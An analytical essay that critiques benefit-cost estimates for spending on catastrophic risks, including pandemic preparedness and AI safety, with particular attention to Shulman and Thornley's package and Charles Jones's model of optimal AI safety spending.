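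Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values for most of their inputs. They used the Department of Transportation's lowest VSL and OMB's highest discount rate, and assumed that all costs come at the start of the decade and all benefits at the end. If costs and benefits were spread evenly over the decade, discounting would affect them equally and the ratio would be 3.2. They also consider their 0.1pp risk reduction cautious, since their best estimate is 0.5pp, which gives a ratio of over 20 with the values in the last row. But 0.5pp is 27% of their baseline risk, and would exceed the entire risk if the baseline were ten times lower.

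### Is 0.1 percentage points a low bar?

Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1pp figure with the imagined worlds described in the first section. They claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000 worlds, and call this a low bar.

One in 1,000 equals 0.1 percentage points, so the thought experiment restates the assumption and adds no evidence for it. It also leaves out how many of the worlds were in danger. With a baseline risk of 1.85%, about 18 of every 1,000 worlds would suffer a catastrophe without the package, and the package has to save one of them. If the baseline is 0.185%, fewer than two would, so saving one means preventing more than half of the catastrophes. Someone who finds "one in 1,000" plausible may think so only because the number is small.

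People who propose a programme tend to be optimistic about it, as the Treasury's adjustments for British construction projects assume. This weakens the defence that a speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, which holds only if the estimate is unbiased. A better defence is that the calculation leaves out every catastrophe that kills fewer than 5 billion people. That omission is large for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley address it in the last part of their argument.

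### Most of the money goes to a small part of the risk

The $400 billion is $319.6 billion rounded up. Most of this is a ten-year extension of the Biden administration's 2023 request for pandemic preparedness and biodefence ($176.4 billion) and a network for detecting new pathogens ($122.4 billion). Another $0.8 billion would strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. AI safety and nuclear risk would get $10 billion each.

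| | Cost | Share of cost | Baseline per decade | Cut in own risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | $299.6 billion | 94% | 0.30% | 15% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 3% | 0.51% | 0.3% |
| AI | $10 billion | 3% | 1.05% | 0.15% |

AI accounts for over half of the baseline risk but receives 3% of the money. To justify their cost, the biological measures have to remove a hundred times as large a share of their own risk as the AI measures do. The package could therefore pass a benefit-cost test even if most of the spending went to measures that would fail it on their own. For example, if the AI measures removed 0.09 percentage points of risk and the biological ones 0.01, the total would be the 0.1 points that Shulman and Thornley assume, but the government would have spent $300 billion on biological measures for $65 billion in benefits.

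The 15% also depends on Toby Ord's estimate of a 3% chance per century of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. Without the last step from 5 billion deaths to extinction, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power laws for terrorism and war imply about 0.19% per century, a sixteenth as much. At that risk, the biological measures would cost more than the benefit of preventing such catastrophes, even if they prevented all of them.

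In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) argues that Ord gives almost no support for his estimate. Ord describes laboratory escapes, the Soviet weapons programme and the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which show that dangerous pathogens escape and that some people want to use them. Thorstad objects that none of this shows anyone could make a pathogen that would end civilisation. According to an expert he quotes, the Soviet programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also notes that the government study of laboratory accidents never mentions extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie link those accidents to extinction using their own figure of 1 in 10,000, which they call "somewhat arbitrary".

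The biosecurity professionals Olvera interviewed in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* have similar doubts about the near future. They consider bioweapons difficult to make and think AI may not soon change this as much as people expect.

One reader replied to Thorstad that Ord's 3% estimate runs to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 could be far more dangerous than it is today. Nobody could have evidence of that yet. This is a fair defence of Ord's estimate, and the weakness of the arguments for a high risk doesn't show that the risk is low. But the reply undermines the assumption of a constant rate behind the 0.30%, because a ten-year package has less risk to reduce if most of the danger comes late in the century.

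### The argument from ordinary pandemics

Shulman and Thornley give a second argument for the biological measures that doesn't require forecasting unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, so the baseline risk is about 1% a year, and the measures would have to remove a fifth of it to achieve that cut.

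The biological measures cost an average of $30 billion a year, so their benefits barely exceed their costs, with a ratio of 1.07. They break even if they reduce the risk by 0.187 percentage points, or 19% of the baseline. This argument requires a larger relative reduction than the one about global catastrophes, but its baseline is much firmer. If the baseline is instead Marani and colleagues' historical estimate of 1.7% a year, the required cut falls to 11%, and with the highest simulated estimate, 3.3%, it falls to 6%. The highest of these three baselines is about three times the lowest.

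The $16 trillion is less certain than it looks. Cutler and Summers, in *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*, estimated it in autumn 2020 by adding four losses:

- $7.6 trillion of economic output by 2030
- $4.4 trillion for 625,000 expected deaths, at $7 million each
- $2.6 trillion for lasting illness among survivors of severe disease
- $1.6 trillion for a year of additional anxiety and depression

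Cutler and Summers assumed too few deaths. The United States has since confirmed over 1.2 million, which adds about $4 trillion to their estimate. Their figure for lost output was probably too high. *A finance and health collaboration to counter pandemic threats* (Hutubessy, Agarwal and Aryaputri, 2024) reports the International Monetary Fund's figure for the whole world through 2024, which is $13.8 trillion. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and a quarter of that loss would be $3.5 trillion, about $4 trillion less than they assumed. The two corrections roughly cancel. A higher value of a statistical life (VSL) would change the total more. At the US health department's central value of $14.1 million, the deaths alone would be valued at nearly $17 trillion.

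### Would the measures prevent a fifth of pandemics?

Shulman and Thornley say that a 20% cut seems easily achievable, but they offer no evidence for it, and little exists. Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no quantitative assessment of how much the roughly $13 billion the US government spent on health security in 2017 had reduced any biological risk. In the most detailed model of a single measure, building vaccine factories in advance removes about 6% of the expected loss from a serious pandemic, so other measures would have to supply the rest of the 20%.

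The World Bank's estimate of 20% poses a problem for Shulman and Thornley, although it appears to support them. The estimate is for a programme that costs about a twelfth as much as the American measures. If that programme came first and worked as the Bank expected, the yearly risk would fall from 1% to 0.8%. Removing a fifth of the remaining risk would then be worth $25.6 billion a year, which is less than the American measures cost.

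The detection network is the hardest item to justify on the basis of ordinary pandemics. The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium's *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposes sequencing the genetic material in rivers and sewage to look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. Testing sewage has worked for a known virus. In 2013 Israel found polio in the sewage of the town of Rahat and vaccinated widely before any child was paralysed. Early warning of a new virus could be worth even more, since people began catching Covid-19 in November 2019 or earlier and nobody detected it until December.

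A network that covers only the United States would detect a new virus only after it had arrived there. The network would help most against a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone falls ill, and such a pathogen is more likely to be a weapon than a natural disease. The frequency of ordinary pandemics is therefore of little use in estimating the network's main benefit, even though the network accounts for two-fifths of the biological spending.

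The consortium suggests that the network could nearly pay for itself by catching invasive species, which cost the United States an estimated $54 billion a year. The network would cost about $12 billion a year, so it would have to prevent 23% of that damage to break even. Much of the damage comes from species that have already spread too far to remove, so the benefit is probably smaller than the consortium suggests, at least at first.

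### Counting both kinds of pandemic

The two arguments can be combined because the same measures could reduce both risks. Suppose the measures cut the yearly chance of an ordinary pandemic and the yearly chance of an engineered one that kills 5 billion people by the same proportion. The next table gives the break-even cut, using a VSL of $7 million, a $16 trillion loss from an ordinary pandemic and a 1% yearly chance of one. The first figure in the table is about half the earlier 15% because costs and benefits fall in the same year and so are not discounted.

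| Yearly chance of the engineered pandemic | Cut needed, engineered pandemics only | Cut needed, both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (from Ord's estimate) | 8% | 5% |
| 0.003% | 77% | 15% |
| 0.0003% | impossible | 18% |
| Zero | impossible | 19% |

If the analysis covers only engineered pandemics, its conclusion depends entirely on the baseline risk. Once ordinary pandemics are included, a risk reduction of only 19% would justify spending $30 billion a year, even for someone who thinks the engineered risk is zero. The main question is then whether that spending can reduce the risk by between 5% and 20%. Tests of detection networks, vaccines and protective equipment could help answer this, but better forecasts of extinction can't.

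The equal proportions are a simplification. If a designed pathogen would evade most countermeasures, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume, the measures would have to provide nearly all their benefit in ordinary pandemics.

### Buying the cheapest protection first

A government could fund only part of the $300 billion. The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium estimated that a pilot at 328 American ports of entry would cost $454 million to set up and $326 million a year to run, or $3.7 billion over a decade. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, the pilot would break even if it removed 0.2% of the risk from engineered pandemics, while the full network would have to remove 6%. If the pilot detected most new pathogens entering the country, spending the other $119 billion on the full network might add little protection.

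Protective equipment could be cheaper still. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, proposed stockpiling a reusable respirator for everyone in the country. If manufacturers could get the price down to $10 each, the stockpile would cost $3.3 billion, plus storage and distribution, and last 20 years. At a VSL of $7 million, with the benefit discounted for ten years at 7%, it would have to avert about 930 expected American deaths in its first decade to justify the $3.3 billion. That is 0.17% of the deaths Ord's baseline implies, or 17% if the baseline is a hundred times lower. It is also less than 1% of the 120,000 deaths the country should expect per decade if a pandemic like Covid-19 comes once a century.

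## How the inputs drive conclusions about AI risk

The argument for spending on biological risk can rest on the record of ordinary pandemics, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters. Conclusions about AI therefore depend on a disputed baseline risk and an effect of spending that nobody has measured. The best-known calculation is in the economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), which finds that the United States should usually spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even counting only benefits to people alive now.

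### The decision problem

In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The catastrophe happens at the end of a period of T years (ten at baseline) or not at all. The person chooses spending x to maximise

**u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = income**

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming c, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it by about 1% a year. Spending should rise until another dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the resulting fall in risk helps. Jones rearranges this condition as

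**s / (1 − s) = elasticity × δ × value of life**

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, so the left side is safety spending divided by consumption. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 if a life is valued at $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which Jones regards as cautious, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

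For a fuller answer, Jones assumes an exponential curve that levels off above zero. If n is total spending in years of GDP, the curve is

**δ = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^n)**

It has three parameters:

- δ₀ is the initial risk, with no spending (1% at baseline).
- φ is the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove (50%).
- ξ is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates (50%).

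At these values, spending a whole year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The recommended spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk can be removed.

He also ran 10 million simulations that drew the inputs from wide ranges, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with zero spending fell to 13%.

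The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, cites the 8.1% figure. That figure averages the best spending level in each simulation, which is not the best level for a government that doesn't know which simulation is right. Suppose the initial risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. In Jones's model, the best spending is zero at the lower risk and 22% of GDP at the higher one, an average of 11%. A government that had to choose before learning the risk should spend 15.8%, the best level for the average risk of 1%.

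### Ten years of effect for one year of cost

Jones's results seem far too high by his own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $136,000 per person. At $10 million per life, removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000 per person, and this spending removes only a third of the risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model counts the benefit of ten years of safety spending but the cost of only one, because it measures the value of life in single years of consumption. The rough estimate has the same problem. An elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth $10 million justify spending $1,000 per person in total, which is 1.8% of one year's consumption but only 0.18% a year over ten years. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* compares this $1,000 with the baseline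 result of 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000, but does not attribute the gap to units.

The next table shows the return on the first dollar of spending when the model includes every year of cost. If that return is less than a dollar, the best amount to spend with an exponential curve is zero.

| Inputs | Jones's result, share of GDP a year | Return on the first dollar, all costs counted |
|---|---|---|
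| Baseline | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| A fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 |
| Catastrophe after five years | 16.9% | $0.52 |

Jones lists 11 cases that count only people alive now, and after this correction the optimal amount of spending is zero in all of them. By a rough calculation, it would also be zero in about 85% of his simulations.

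Spending on AI safety could still be worthwhile after this correction. For a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the initial risk by ten, so Jones's 15.8% is correct for a risk of 10%, and his 8.3% for a risk of 5%. The median in the AI Impacts survey was also 5%, but for a broader outcome and with no ten-year limit. Jones kept his original conclusions in the abstract of the published version, a chapter in a 2025 University of Chicago Press book.

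### The risk at which spending starts

In Jones's units, the return on the first dollar is

**−T × ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ₀ × βV**

and the best spending is zero if this is below 1. At baseline, −T × ln(1 − ξ) is 6.93 and φ is 0.5. βV is 122, because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only three-quarters of them left after a decade, and Jones then discounts their value. The first dollar therefore breaks even at an initial risk of 1 / (6.93 × 0.5 × 122), or 0.24%. Jones approximates 6.93 by ξ × T, which is 5, and rounds 122 to 120, which gives 0.33%. Counting all ten years of cost raises the exact threshold to 2.4%.

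Current forecasts fall on both sides of Jones's threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the 2026 panel of experts gave a median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 of 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By that comparison, the country should spend nothing if progress is slow and several per cent of GDP or more if it is rapid.

The comparison is rough because the period and the event both differ. The forecasts to 2030 cover less than five years, while Jones's baseline period is ten years. Extending them to ten years at the constant rates implied by the panel's forecasts for 2050 gives about 0.3% with slow AI progress and 2.1% with rapid progress. Both figures are above Jones's 0.24% and below the corrected 2.4%. The units therefore affect the conclusion more than the speed of AI progress does.

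The panel's catastrophe is also much less severe, killing more than a tenth of humanity, while in Jones's model everyone dies. If the typical catastrophe killed 20% of people, a 2.1% chance of one would add only 0.42 percentage points to each person's risk of death. The forecasts presumably also allow for expected safety work, whereas δ₀ is the risk with no safety work.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that Jones and similar writers assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If it would do so only half the time, the baseline risk would fall by a further half.

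### An effectiveness parameter without data

Jones has no data on the effectiveness of spending, and his simulations let ξ take any value from 0% to 99%. His rough estimate shows how loosely evidence constrains such inputs. The March 2025 paper used an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, while his slides from that July used an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. Both pairs give 1.8%. He listed the evidence on effectiveness among the open questions.

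The finding that some countries should spend nothing depends on the exponential form. If the elasticity were 0.01 at every level of spending, some spending would always be worthwhile, as with the logarithmic curve. At a risk of 1%, the best total would be the $1,000 per person calculated above. For 340 million Americans, that is $34 billion a year for ten years.

Jones's curve is probably too pessimistic about small budgets. It implies that the first $10 billion would reduce risk by about 0.0001 percentage points, while the AI measures in Shulman and Thornley's package would need to reduce it by about 0.0016 percentage points to justify the same spending. Jones calibrated the curve by asking what a whole year's GDP would achieve, which is weak evidence of what the best few research projects or safety tests would achieve. But nobody has shown that those projects would reduce risk by 0.0016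 percentage points.

The newest models have the same gap. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, says nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues asked experts in a Delphi study to assume practical safeguards, but their count of the risks that stayed above 10% doesn't show how far any probability fell.

### The comparison with Covid-19

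Jones supports his numbers by comparing AI to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a risk of death of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

The analogy leaves out how much the spending reduces the risk. A loss of 4% of one year's GDP is about $3,400 per person, which breaks even if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.034pp. The 0.3% is roughly the share of people who died despite the precautions, so to break even, staying at home had to prevent about one death for every nine that occurred. That is easy to believe, because people who avoid each other can't infect each other. On Jones's baseline curve, spending 4% of a year's GDP would lower a 0.3% risk from AI by only 0.004pp, about an eighth of the reduction needed to break even.

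The 4% loss also occurred in a single year, which is equivalent to 0.4% a year over a decade. Jones accepts that the country did not choose this loss as the best response. In 2020, he and two colleagues estimated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid Covid-19 deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. That estimate is for avoiding the deaths entirely, and does not show what a particular measure would achieve.

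Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds that the risk from AI is more speculative than Covid-19, whose deaths and costs were well defined, and that it is less clear what spending on AI risk would buy. He suggests also comparing AI risk with climate change, on which the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. He also notes that an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. AI could concentrate power or leave most people without work, and the value of a statistical life can't measure those losses.

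Lashkari quotes two critics who say that the survey questions behind Jones's baseline assume a pessimistic view of AI, which would be a reason to use a lower probability of catastrophe. He also mentions ambiguity aversion, which would have the opposite effect by giving more weight to the worst plausible probability. Finally, he argues that governments will learn about the danger as AI develops and so should be able to revise their spending, whereas Jones's model allows only one decision.

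### What governments pay to avoid extinction

Jones assumes that the loss from extinction equals the sum of the losses from individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests this assumption against spending on asteroid risk. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending lowered the chance of a devastating impact by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. Across 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected deaths averted, at $0.75 million per death. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

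Her estimate is probably too low, because it counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed the whole population. Leaving out such impacts raises the estimate to about $1.2 million. The calculation also gives the average price the country paid, which may be less than it was willing to pay. Paying $1 for life-saving medicine doesn't mean someone values their life at only $1. The estimate is still fair evidence that governments spend less on preventing catastrophes than the VSL would justify.

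Chevalier's point about free-riding matters more for the benefit-cost calculation. A country that pays to make AI safer protects everyone, so other countries may leave the work to it. If one country instead slows its own AI development, others may speed up. The relevant risk reduction is what remains after other countries respond.

People may also value protection less if they expect to die in some other catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. The effect is modest at the risks discussed here. A separate 1% yearly risk of extinction would reduce expected remaining life from 30 years to about 26, lowering the value of preventing an AI catastrophe by 14%.

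### Current spending on AI safety

Nobody seems to have a reliable total for current spending on AI risk. An article reprinted by DT Next puts it at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. That would be $30 million a year if the article's baseline is $100 billion, or about $90 million if it is 1% of GDP. Either sum is too small to include much of the work inside AI companies. Chevalier reports that Congress and the President reduced spending on AI risk in the 2026 budgets.

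The share of computing power that a company devotes to safety may be more informative than its safety spending. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, spread over four years. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Neither figure measures what companies actually devote to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) assumes a share of 5%.

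Justifying an increase in current spending requires a much smaller reduction in risk than justifying spending 1% of GDP. The next table gives the total cut in the probability of extinction that would justify ten years of extra spending if 340 million American lives are valued at $10 million each, without discounting.

| Extra spending per year | Break-even cut | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 0.1% risk |
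|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.00003pp | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| $34 billion | 0.01pp | 1% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 0.03pp | 3% | 29% |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | 0.09pp | 9% | 91% |

In slides from August 2025, Jones concluded that spending $100 billion a year is straightforward to justify. That holds if the money removes at least 3% of a 1% risk, but his own curve implies that it would remove only about 1.1% of that risk. In a January 2026 interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), he said that the right amount is far above current spending and should be at least 1% of GDP. Concluding that spending should be far higher requires little evidence about effectiveness, but setting the minimum at 1% of GDP requires a great deal.

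It is also unclear whether the field could use so much money. When Lashkari wrote, all investment in AI was about 1% of US GDP, so spending another 1% on safety would have matched it. A sudden increase that large would probably raise the pay of existing researchers before it produced many new ones. Computing power is easier to buy, but it helps only if researchers have useful experiments to run.

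AI safety spending can also pass a benefit-cost test without being the best use of money. The online post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* claims that spending should be more than a thousand times higher. A commenter objects that some health charities in poor countries save lives for about $5,000 each. To match them, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to avert 200,000 expected deaths worldwide, which requires cutting the probability of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points. That is about 85 times the cut needed to pass a benefit-cost test that counts only American lives.

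### Delay as a cost

Most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops, as Lashkari points out, so their budgets may be only a small part of their cost. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect rapid progress to bring large gains in health and income, which a delay would postpone.

These lost benefits can greatly increase the risk reduction needed to justify a policy. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If advanced AI would halve that rate as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.45% of the population. To save as many lives, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.45pp, which is almost half of a 1% risk. Most of those who die each year are old. If they lose a third as many years of life as the average American would lose in an extinction, the requirement falls to 0.15pp. At $10 million per life,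 that is still equivalent to $5 trillion of spending. Halving the death rate immediately is a very optimistic assumption, though, since new treatments take years to test and distribute.

Jones's 2024 paper on growth and existential risk shows how much the acceptable risk depends on AI's benefits. If AI raised economic growth to 10% a year, people who value each doubling of income equally would accept a 33% chance of extinction to get it. More risk-averse people would accept 2% or less, but if AI also halved death rates, even they would accept about 25%. An online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, considers pauses in AI development. In the results from its corrected code, some pause is best for some input values.

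Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, a planner would pay heavily to reduce extinction risk and would often prefer not to develop AI that can do every job if some risk remained. That preference reverses only if the benefit of extra income can grow without limit. Their abstract originally called current AI safety efforts "vastly insufficient", but the version revised in April 2026 says only "insufficient". A high willingness to pay for safety doesn't show that any available programme could reduce the risk.

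Gan models delay in more detail. His scenario covers the 18 months in which AI would go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at virtually every mental task. He takes the scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A regulator promises both to keep the monthly risk below about 1% and not to delay any advance in AI by more than a year.

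Without protection, the most capable system would exceed the ceiling by a factor of 57, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can keep both promises. At the assumed productivity, the cheapest plan of the kind he studies devotes 7.5 months to safety before development resumes and costs customers 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years.

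Companies could instead take computing power for safety from their customers and develop new systems on the original schedule. In Gan's other paper, customers lose about two months' worth of services under a plan of this kind. The plan lowers the probability of catastrophe by 24 percentage points (from 75% to 51%), or by 11 points (from 25% to 14%) if the danger is smaller to begin with. Customers lose the same amount in both cases, and both reductions depend on the same unmeasured productivity.
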